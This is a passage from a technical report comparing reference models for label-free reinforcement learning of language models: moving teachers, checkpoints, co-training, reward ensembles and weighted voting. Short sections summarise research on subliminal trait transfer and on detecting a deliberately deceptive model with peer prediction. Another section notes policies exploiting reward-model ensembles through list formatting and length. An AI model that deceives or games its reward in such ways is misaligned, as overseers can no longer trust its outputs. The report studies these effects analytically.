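| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The moving teacher beat the frozen copy by 1.3 to 2.8 points. A frozen copy can't collapse, but its labels don't improve either. With Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, label accuracy stayed at around 25% for the frozen copy and rose steadily for the moving teacher. For the self-vote, it rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

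On MATH, the moving teacher did as well as true answers or slightly better. On DAPO-14k, it fell 3.7 points short for Qwen3-8B-Base, and on AIME the gap was about 8 points. Inherited mistakes would produce this pattern, since the starting model's vote is wrong on more questions in a harder training set.

The self-vote scores seem to come from models that hadn't yet collapsed. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the scores in the main results are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues list elsewhere as measured before the collapse. Choosing when to stop training requires labelled validation questions, which a truly label-free run doesn't have, so the comparison probably understates the practical value of stability.

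Yang and colleagues reran Co-rewarding-II for their Co-RL paper and got less favourable results. The first three columns of numbers use their seven benchmarks. The last two use only GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC, and show the moving teacher's gain over the self-vote, first in Yang and colleagues' rerun and then in Zhang and colleagues' MATH runs.

| Policy | Self-vote | Moving teacher | Gain | Mathematics gain, rerun | Mathematics gain, original |
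| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 45.6 | −1.7 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.1 | 41.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 55.8 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.1 | 46.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 | Not tested |

Both papers find that the moving teacher helps Qwen2.5-7B but not Qwen2.5-3B, and their results differ on Llama-3.2-3B. The training sets and rollout counts differ somewhat, and both papers appear to rely on single runs, so a difference of 2 or 3 points isn't surprising.

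In the rerun, the moving teacher beat self-voting only on the two models whose self-vote training had failed, Qwen2.5-7B, which collapsed, and Llama-3.1-8B, which declined steadily. Where self-voting held up, the teacher's slower-changing labels seem to have hurt performance slightly. The teacher therefore seems to help more by preventing collapse than by providing better labels.

### Earlier checkpoints

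A moving teacher blends past policies into one model. A designer could instead keep the past checkpoints separate and let each one vote. This would help if earlier checkpoints can solve problems that later ones miss.

They often can, according to Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems with true answers, saved eight checkpoints from each run, and tested every checkpoint with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, the results were:

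| Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | Lost by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| GPQA | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

The abstract describes such losses as shares of the final errors, but the paper defines them as shares of all questions. The MATH-500 loss is 60% of the final errors.

These figures overstate how much knowledge the policy loses. GPQA questions have four options, so at least one of eight random guessers would be right 90% of the time. On any benchmark, a tiny change in the weights can flip an answer when two options are almost equally probable.

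Voting is a fairer test, because lucky answers rarely win a majority. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem, either all from the final checkpoint or eight from each of the eight checkpoints. Using all eight checkpoints raised majority accuracy by more than 8 points on AIME 2024, and by more than 7 on both AMC and AIME 2025. On a 30-problem AIME, 8 points is only two or three problems, but accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared the mixed vote only with the final checkpoint, so part of the gain could come from earlier checkpoints that were better than the final one.

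They also compared the last three checkpoints with a mixed-family pool of the final checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. With 64 votes, the checkpoints scored more than 4 points higher on AIME 2024 and more than 9 points higher on both AMC and AIME 2025. The outside models were probably much weaker on these problems, so the result may not count against mixing families itself. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, for example, untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 22% on AMC, while untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 33%. In a pool of three, two weak voters can easily outweigh the benefit of having models that make different mistakes.

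The earliest checkpoint is the model from which fine-tuning started. Li and colleagues compared 13 published reasoning models with their starting models and found that, on average, the starting model was right and the fine-tuned model wrong on 9.5% of all questions. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, for example, scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from its starting model's 42.5%. The complementarity of these two models is high, at 32.5%, but the starting model could correct the fine-tuned model on only 9.2% of the questions, because on the other 23.3% only the fine-tuned model is right.

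Old checkpoints take little space if the trainer uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small matrices to add to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. All the checkpoints can share one copy of the base model in memory. Li and colleagues repeated the AIME test with eight LoRA checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, and the mixed vote again beat the final checkpoint.

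All of these tests pool answers after training. During a label-free run, old checkpoints would be better references than the self-vote if the policy started to collapse, because they would keep voting as they did before. But they come from the same run, so any mistake that the base model makes consistently will appear in every vote. The frozen-copy results suggest that old checkpoints would make training more stable without improving the labels much.

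### A second copy that trains separately

Co-RL's same-model version trains two copies of the policy on each other's votes. The copies start out identical, so on every question they have the same probability $p$ of being right. Yang and colleagues' condition for success is that the two probabilities sum to more than 1. Here that means $p > 1/2$, which is also the condition for a self-vote. In theory, the second copy therefore doesn't change which answers the policy ends up with.

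Taking labels from a second copy of the model, instead of from the policy itself, moves the policy faster toward the answer it already favors. Suppose each rollout is right with probability $p=0.7$ and each copy samples three rollouts. If the policy labels itself, it learns nothing when all three rollouts agree, and when they disagree the label is right 70% of the time. The other copy's majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, however the policy's rollouts turn out. As a result, the average step toward the right answer is 42% larger. At $p=0.3$, the average step toward the wrong answer is also 42% larger.

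Random differences between the copies' rollouts can make them diverge, but the same theory predicts that mutual labels bring them back together when they are on opposite sides of 1/2. At the end of training, the majority votes of two copies agreed on 79.8% of questions on average, compared with 68.4% for models from different families. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise, since two votes of 12 rollouts each from one unchanged model also sometimes differ.

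The second copy still did better than the moving teacher on both 3B models, by 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.9 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The theory gives little reason to think these gains came from correcting the base model's errors. More likely, the models learned faster because the labels were less noisy, though the Llama difference is small enough to be chance.

### Specialists from one lineage

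Fine-tuning on different data can produce much larger differences between related models. Yuan and colleagues tested this by pairing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in RLCCF, their pooled-vote method. They used 100 problems from MATH-500 and 100 from the execution part of LiveCodeBench, which asks what a given program will output. These questions have short answers that models can vote on. The reward used 64 samples per problem and the update used 16.

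Each model did well in its own specialty and poorly in the other's. The pair's accuracy on the mixed set rose steadily during training and was much higher overall than that of either model alone. Yuan and colleagues present this only as accuracy curves from one small experiment, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

The result shows that two checkpoints of the same base model can make up for each other's weaknesses across subjects. The Math model is stronger on the mathematics problems, so the main requirement there is that the Coder model doesn't outvote it. RLCCF's weighting by self-consistency probably helps with this, because a model's answers tend to be more scattered outside its specialty and so count for less.

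Two mathematics specialists from the same base would be a harder test. Both might be competent on every question, but they could also share the base's misconceptions about mathematics, as the related models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* shared errors about obscure facts. For a run on mathematics alone, adding a coding specialist gives the pool a model with different weights, but that model is a weaker voter.

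### Whether traits pass between relatives

Besides sharing wrong answers, a fine-tuned reference might pass unwanted traits to a policy with the same base. The concern comes from *subliminal learning*, an effect researchers described in 2025, in which a model that trains on another model's outputs picks up some of that model's traits, such as a favourite animal, even when the outputs are only lists of numbers. The effect appears mainly when the two models start from the same base.

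A voting reference has a much narrower channel for passing on traits than copied text does. In subliminal learning, the student imitates every token the other model wrote, whereas with an agreement reward the policy learns only from its own rollouts, and the reference only determines which ones are rewarded. The eight rollouts 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 9, 5 and 4 contain six different answers, so the label can pick out one of six groups or none, which is at most 2.8 bits of information for the whole question. A trait could pass through the votes only if it affected the reference's final answers, and a favourite animal seems unlikely to affect answers to mathematics problems.

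A reference can pass on more of its traits when the reward is a likelihood, as in Cross-Model Entropy, because its preferences in wording or tone can then affect the reward even when the final answer is the same. If a designer doesn't trust a fine-tuned checkpoint's other traits, it is safer to use it only for votes on short answers.

### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining

All the relatives so far share one pretraining run. The clearest test of how much this matters is an older experiment on *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of pretraining data they saw. The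 team then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they diverged when each picked the best of many sampled responses. Models with the same pretraining rated each other's picks too highly, while models with different pretraining scored those picks much lower. Two models with different pretraining picked different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

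Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models at a time. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the summary with the highest average score beat one from the original summarization model.

| Reward models (3 billion parameters) | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

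New fine-tuning seeds added 2.0 points, and new pretraining seeds added 2.7 more. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it might share their mistakes. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining seeds. On a second task, helpful dialogue, PaLM 2's judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when they picked from sampled responses.

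Models with different pretraining still shared many errors. When the team used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, the share of dialogue answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another they became short and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't prevent them. On the task with short summaries, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

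These reward models score text instead of voting on answers, so the size of the effect won't carry over to agreement rewards. Still, the results suggest that separate fine-tuning removes only part of the error that models share through a common base, and that models pretrained separately on similar data also share some error.

Few designers can afford to pretrain a current model several times, so separate pretraining usually means using a model from another developer. Much of the later work on reward-model ensembles has tried to cut costs instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes three approaches: putting several small output layers on one shared model, using an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. It reports that the LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better than the output layers did. All three approaches save memory by having the models share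 more weights, so they give up the separate pretraining that helped most in the 2023 experiment.

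## References of different sizes

Developers usually release a model family in several sizes, so a designer can also pick a reference that is larger or smaller than the policy. Unlike checkpoints of one base model, models of different sizes are usually pretrained separately, though on similar data. Size affects how often a reference is right, how many mistakes it shares with the policy, and how much the run costs.

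### What a size gap does to the error measures

A gap in accuracy makes two models look more independent than they are. Suppose a large model is right on 90% of questions and a small one on 60%, and the small one never solves a question that the large one misses, so it can never correct the large one. Their complementarity is still 30% and their error correlation is only 0.41, similar to the values for the cross-family pairs in Yang and colleagues' MATH test.

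The figures from that MATH test allow a rough estimate of how often each model could correct the other:

| Policy | Reference | Reference right, policy wrong | Same wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | about 19% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | about 11% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | about 5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | about 6% | 1.8% |

Based on these numbers, the 7B model should be a very useful reference for the 3B model, but the 3B model should be a poor reference for the 7B model.

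Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured error correlations among much larger models. Repeated samples from one model had an average correlation of 0.68. Three Qwen3 models with 32 to 235 billion parameters had 0.52, and four models from different developers had 0.47. Liu takes this as evidence that using different families reduces shared errors more than using different sizes. But the difference between the last two figures comes almost entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On the other four benchmarks, both groups average about 0.49. By this measure, models of different sizes from one family may be about as independent as models from different developers, though error correlation doesn't show whether their wrong answers match. Accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so a larger, more competent reference may also share more errors.

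### Training a 3B and a 7B model together

Yang and colleagues tested a size gap by co-training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on each other's votes. The table gives averages over their seven benchmarks, taken from the current version of the paper. The untrained 3B model scores 42.1% in that version and 40.7% in the first version.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
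| Untrained | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Self-vote | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| True answers | 47.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as a fixed teacher | – | 55.8 |
| The other Qwen model, co-trained | 47.8 | 57.4 |
| A Llama model of similar size, co-trained | 49.3 (with rephrased questions) | 58.2 |

Both models improved. The 7B result is a case of *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model provides the training signal for a stronger one. With the 3B partner, the 7B model finished 2.5 points above its self-vote run, but that run collapsed, so it is a low baseline. RENT, which rewards confident predictions, took the same model to 56.7%, only 0.7 points below the result with the 3B partner.

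With the 3B model as a frozen teacher, the 7B model reached 55.8%, 1.6 points less than with co-training. A weaker frozen reference can limit a stronger policy, while a co-trained reference's labels improve during the run. This probably explains the difference, though 1.6 points isn't far outside the noise in these benchmarks.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a slightly better partner for the 7B model than the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, even though it was weaker at the training material. Before training, Llama scored 49.6% on MATH-500, against 55.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's lower wrong agreement with the 7B model could make up for its lower accuracy, but the 0.8-point difference between the two partners is too small to confirm this.

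More surprisingly, the 3B model gained only 0.5 points over self-voting from a much stronger relative, yet it reached 49.3% with a Llama model of its own size. One of the two models in the Llama run also received rephrased questions, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of family. In the earlier runs without rephrasing, the 3B model did about as well with Llama as with a second copy of itself, and no better with its 7B relative.

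This doesn't show that large references are useless to small policies. In a run this short, the 3B model did only as well with true answers as with its self-vote, so a more accurate reference couldn't add much either. A run long enough for the self-vote to start failing would be a fairer test.

In Yang and colleagues' three-model runs, Phi-4-mini-Instruct was another strong model with weaker partners. It scored 48.7% untrained, well above the two models it trained with, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training with them it reached 52.6%, compared with 51.4% for its self-vote. But 0.9 of those 1.2 points come from GPQA, where the difference is 13 multiple-choice questions.

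### One pool, two policy sizes

Liu studied size differently, by holding the references fixed and changing the policy. The training method was also simpler. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the trainer samples eight solutions to each question, keeps up to two whose final answer matches the label, and fine-tunes the policy to imitate them. Liu trained on 6,000 GSM8K questions and used Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B as references. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points.

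| Source of the label | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 7B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Three references | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the pool beat the self-vote by 3 points for the 1.5B policy, whose references were all larger. For the 7B policy, which was at least as large as any reference, the self-vote beat the pool by half a point. Liu writes that the references matched or beat the self-vote on every benchmark at 7B, but the listed gains are slightly lower with the references than with the self-vote on MATH-500 and GPQA.

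Liu's explanation is that a stronger model's own samples are already reliable, so it has less to learn from others. The results fit this explanation, but the smaller policy is an instruct model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) and the larger is a base model (Qwen2.5-7B), so they differ in more than size. Liu ran each condition once, and 3 points on MATH-500 is 15 problems. Liu also tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 76% on MATH-500, but none of the labels, including the true answers, improved it.

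### Eight scorers for one small policy

Gorbett and Shirazi made the widest comparison of references for a single policy. Their Cross-Model Entropy reward is the likelihood of the policy's response under another model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, under eight conditions. One reference had random weights. Three came from the policy's family: its starting model, the instruction-tuned version of that model, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The rest came from other families and had between 270 million and 4 billion parameters.

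GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the trained policy's win rates against the untrained policy and against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, counting ties as half a win. It also includes the untrained policy and a run with RENT for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Against the untrained policy | Against the Instruct model |
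| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 50% by definition | 23.0% |
| RENT | 58.0% | 16.0% |
| Scorer with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The policy's own starting model | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it, the largest scorer | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Every scorer with trained weights did better than the random one, with win rates of at least 59.2% against the untrained policy. The smallest, gemma-3-270m-it, had the lowest win rate in this group, and larger scorers generally did better. But the trend wasn't smooth, and a smaller scorer from another family tied with gemma-4-E4B-it at 70.0%.

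Comparisons with the untrained policy alone would make the weaker rewards look better than they are. Against the Instruct model (second column), the random scorer's 5.8-point lift disappears and RENT's lift becomes a 7-point loss. With the policy's own model as the scorer, the gain shrinks to about 2 points, which is close to the sampling error for 805 prompts. Only the large cross-family scorer shows a clear gain in both columns.

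Going from the 0.5B to the 1.5B Qwen scorer added nothing. A policy can raise the agreement reward by moving closer to the scorer or by making its responses less varied. If the scorer is the policy's own starting model, the distance between them starts at zero, so the first updates can raise the reward only by making responses more predictable, which makes it very close to a reward for confidence.

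A larger relative differs from the smaller model, but if it learned from similar text, it will tend to assign high probability to the same responses. GRPO compares the rollouts for one prompt only with each other, so two scorers that rank them the same way, with similar gaps between them, produce nearly the same update. The larger relative can add something only where its ranking differs from the smaller one's. Gorbett and Shirazi don't report how often the rankings differed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The evidence also covers only one increase in size, from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a 72B relative might well behave differently.

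Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in verification experiments, using verifiers with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger verifiers were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct solutions, but they did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones. Among DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, larger verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from related models.

The Cross-Model Entropy results have other limits. The policies in the main experiments had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the gains were small for those already instruction-tuned, with win rates of 52.5% and 53.3% against their starting models. The reward directly trains the policies to imitate the larger Gemma model's style, and the judges may prefer that style whether or not the answers are more accurate. No human rated the responses. Gorbett and Shirazi also describe the scorer in their main experiments as gemma-3n-E4B-it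 in one place and the much smaller gemma-3-1b-it in another, so the sweep is the safer guide to the effect of size.

### When weaker models make a mixture worse

Research on combining answers at test time gives more evidence about weak but different models. In a *mixture of agents*, several proposer models answer a question, and an aggregator model reads their answers and writes a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that several different proposers consistently gave better results than one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*.

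Li and colleagues took the same six open models and compared combining one answer from each with combining six answers from the best, WizardLM-2-8x22B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mixture won 59.1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, the six combined WizardLM answers won 65.7%, and a single WizardLM answer won 53.1%. The six models averaged only about 37% on their own, so mixing them greatly lowered the average quality of the answers being combined. Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 experiment found the opposite because it used a weaker model as its single proposer.

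They then built more than 70 mixtures from three specialist models and measured the quality and diversity of each. Quality was the average accuracy of the proposers, and diversity was the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers in a set. The table shows how many points the final accuracy rose when either property rose by one standard deviation.

| Benchmark | Quality | Diversity |
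| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Diversity helped at a given level of quality, but quality mattered more on all three benchmarks.

Adding a second model can lower accuracy even when it is only slightly weaker than the first. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on MMLU and then added a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about as accurate as Qwen on MMLU, raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct, which is about 5% less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5%. Combining two similarly accurate models didn't always beat using the better one alone. With six answers in total, three each from Qwen and Llama gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama.

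Mixing worked best when the models had different specialties and the subject of the next question wasn't known in advance. On an even blend of the three benchmarks, a mixture of the mathematics and coding specialists scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six answers from the best all-round model. Choosing the right specialist for each subject scored 62.7%.

These results apply fairly directly to a pooled vote, because a weak reference also makes the pooled label less accurate. Liu found that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On a coding benchmark, for example, four models voting based on how their programs behaved scored 90.9%, while the best of them scored 93.3% alone.

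These test-time results apply less well to a policy that learns from a single reference. An aggregator can copy a bad answer into its output, whereas a wrong vote does no harm if none of the policy's rollouts match it. When the policy is the strongest model available, taking more samples from the best model means returning to the self-vote. A repeated mistake affects only one question at test time, but in training the update makes that mistake more likely next time. A weaker model from another family can therefore be worth using in training even if it would lower the accuracy of a combined answer, as the 7B Qwen's results with Llama suggest.

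### A scorer sixty times smaller

The largest size gap in recent training experiments comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They used *peer prediction*, which rewards an answer for helping a separate scorer to predict what other models answered. For participant $s$ with answer $A_s$, the score from one scorer is

$$\sum_t\left[\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)\right]$$

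where $A_t$ is the answer of participant $t$. If the scorer gives another participant's answer a probability of 2%, and 10% after reading $A_s$, then $A_s$ earns $\log 5$, or about 1.6. An answer that halves the probability earns −0.7.

The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with instructions to deceive. The scorer, SmolLM-135M, had only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking either SmolLM or a 7B model to judge the answers.

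In separate tests without training, model judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive participants 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer.

A tiny scorer can do this because it only has to detect which answers are related, while the other 8B participants supply the knowledge. Those participants are the references in this report's terms, and they are as large as the policy, so the result doesn't show that a 135M model could vote usefully on an 8B model's training questions. If all four participants make the same mistake, their answers predict each other well and the mistake scores highly. Peer prediction also had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that nobody had trained to deceive, so it seems to restore honesty more than it adds competence.

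### What large references cost

In co-training, a partner of a different size adds proportionally more trained parameters when the policy is the smaller model. Adding a 3B partner to a 7B policy raises the number of trained parameters by about 43%, while adding a 7B partner to a 3B policy more than triples it. In Yang and colleagues' runs, adding the 3B partner came with a gain of 2.5 points over the self-vote, and adding the 7B partner came with a gain of 0.5 points.

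A frozen reference needs no training, but sampling from a very large one still takes a lot of compute. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes roughly six more. Suppose a 3B policy makes two passes over 10,000 questions, generating 12 rollouts of 1,000 tokens per question on each pass, and a frozen reference's votes come from a single set of 12 rollouts per question.

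| Frozen reference | Memory to sample | Computation, relative to training the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 6 GB | 0.13 times |
| 7B | 14 GB | 0.3 times |
| 70B | 140 GB | 2.9 times |

Co-training the 70B model would take about 23 times the policy's computation, plus roughly 1,120 GB of memory for its weights, gradients and optimizer. A group with enough hardware for this would probably rather train the 70B model as the policy than as a reference.

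A likelihood scorer has to process every new rollout, but this is much faster than generating one because the scorer processes all the tokens in a single forward pass. Peer prediction needs several of these passes for each answer. Qiu and colleagues estimate that evaluating two 8B models on 37,000 questions with a 7B scorer takes 20 to 80 GPU-hours, compared with 10 to 30 for evaluating one 8B model with an ordinary judge.

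Liu describes a way to get by with fewer answers from a pool of models. Two models answer every question, and two more answer only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, this took an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of 4, with the same 95.6% accuracy as the full pool. On AIME and GPQA, the first two models disagreed on 60 to 70% of questions, so the reduction was much smaller. A designer could use the same rule to run a large reference only when two smaller ones disagree, but the large one would then never correct a mistake that the smaller ones share.

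## Combining references of unequal quality

Models of different sizes or families usually differ in accuracy too. Whether adding a weaker reference to the pool helps depends on the voting rule. Under a plain majority vote, weaker references can lower accuracy, as in the pool of 90%, 60% and 60%, where the vote was less accurate than the strongest member.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 85.8% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, while Gemma-2-2B scored 56.6% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 51.0%. A majority vote of the three scored 72.9%, 13 points below Qwen alone.

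### Weighting votes by the odds of being right

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members differ in ability. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state their result, the best rule for independent voters and two equally likely answers gives each vote the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

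where $p_i$ is the voter's competence. The reason is that independent evidence multiplies the odds. A vote from a reference at 90% multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and a vote from one at 60% multiplies them by 1.5. If the strong reference opposes both weak ones, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, in its favour. In logarithms, that is 2.20 against 0.81. The strong model decides every question, and accuracy stays at 90%. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* calls this the expert rule.

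Weaker references start to matter when they are numerous or accurate enough. With one reference at 90% accuracy and four at 70%, an equal vote is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less than the strong reference alone. With log-odds weights, the strong reference is outvoted only when all four others disagree with it, and accuracy rises to 91.7%. If six references at 60% replaced the four, they would also have to be unanimous to outvote the strong reference, and they would add only 0.1 points to its accuracy alone.

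The best weights can also have the same effect as dropping the weak members. With three references at 80% accuracy and two at 55%, the log-odds rule gives the same result as an equal vote of the strong three. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the conditions for this.

Liu found that weighting votes by accuracy changed results by at most 1.1 points, and concluded that a plain majority is the right rule. But Liu made the weights proportional to accuracy, which is a much weaker correction. In the pool of references with 90%, 60% and 60% accuracy, the two weaker references would still outvote the strongest by 1.2 to 0.9.

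The simplest way to estimate a reference's competence is to measure its accuracy on a labelled sample. With 200 questions, the weight of a reference with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.24, which is usually small enough. Very small samples are risky because a reference that gets every question right would receive infinite weight. For these, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight $\hat p_i-\tfrac12$, where $\hat p_i$ is the measured accuracy. This weight stays finite but makes less use of a single very accurate reference.

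### Two weak votes can beat a strong one

The log-odds proof, which *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates, covers questions with two possible answers. Mathematics problems usually have many more. If a question has $k$ possible answers and a reference spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones, the same reasoning gives

$$w_i=\log\frac{(k-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With 100 wrong answers to choose from, the reference at 90% has a weight of 6.8 and those at 60% have 5.0 each. When the two weak references agree, they should now outvote the strong one, because they would rarely give the same wrong answer by chance. When all three disagree, the strong one's answer should be used. This rule is right 93.5% of the time, so the weak references now add 3.5 percentage points instead of nothing.

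The gain depends on how often the weak references make the same mistake, and it disappears if they give the same wrong answer on 25% of the questions that both get wrong. In the MATH test, this rate was 6% for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but in the multiple-choice data it was typically 42% to 60%. A weak reference from another family may therefore be worth including for numerical answers but not for multiple choice.

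This may also explain the loss on MultiArith, where answers are numbers. If the three models erred independently, at least two would be right on about 72% of the questions, close to what the vote scored. Most of the loss probably came from questions on which all three answers differed. Using Qwen's answer for those questions could have raised the vote's accuracy to around 90%, though correlated errors would reduce the gain.

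### Counting one opinion twice

Log-odds weights go wrong when references share errors. Suppose one reference is right on 80% of two-answer questions, which gives it a weight of 1.39, and two others are right on 70%, which gives them a weight of 0.85 each. Whenever the two weaker references agree, they outvote the stronger one, even when they are making the same mistake.

| How the pair errs | True weight of the pair's agreement | Accuracy if the pair can outvote the strong reference |
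| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 1.69 | 82.6% |
| Copying one draw, half the time | 1.12 | 76.3% |
| Copying one draw, always | 0.85 | 70.0% |

In the last row, the pair's two votes carry only as much information as one, but the rule counts both. Even in the middle row, the rule should follow the strong reference, which would keep accuracy at 80%. The correct weight for the pair's agreement is the logarithm of the ratio of how often both are right to how often both are wrong. A designer can measure this on the same labelled sample as the individual accuracies. For several checkpoints of one base model, giving the group a single vote is a reasonable default.

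In a follow-up paper, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush identified the best rule for combining votes under patterns of total interdependence. Language models' votes are usually partially dependent, and finding the best rule in that case requires the models' joint error rates.

### Weighting by self-consistency

RLCCF needs no labelled sample, because it weights each model by its self-consistency $SC_n$. All $K$ of a model's rollouts carry this weight, and $K\cdot SC_n$ of them give its most common answer, which therefore receives a total of

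$$K\cdot SC_n\times SC_n=K\,SC_n^2$$

A model that gives the same answer in all its rollouts has four times the influence of a model that gives its most common answer in half of them. With a plain count, it would have only twice the influence.

Yuan and colleagues trained the same four models with and without these weights. The scores are averages over their four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Gain from the weights | With weights | With a plain count |
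| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | +1.04 | 38.48 | 37.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.86 | 40.60 | 39.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.42 | 25.51 | 25.09 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | +0.26 | 39.80 | 39.54 |
| Majority vote of all four | +1.29 | 50.90 | 49.61 |

All the differences favour the weights, but this is weaker evidence than five separate successes would be. The four models learn from the same labels, so one lucky run would improve the results of all four.

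Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that self-consistency and accuracy on MATH-500 correlate at 0.89 to 0.99 within each model, so a model is more often right when its rollouts agree. But the vote also depends on differences in consistency between models, and one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

Self-consistency weights backfire when one of the four models gives the same wrong answer in every rollout. If the other three all give the right answer most often and scatter their remaining rollouts across different wrong answers, a plain count picks the right answer once they give it in more than a third of their rollouts. With self-consistency weights, they need to give it in more than 58%.

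Training makes this more likely, because a collapsing model is given more weight. If all the models become fully consistent, their weights become equal and the rule becomes a plain count again. Fixing the weights before training would prevent both problems, but the weights would then not reflect any real improvement.

### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

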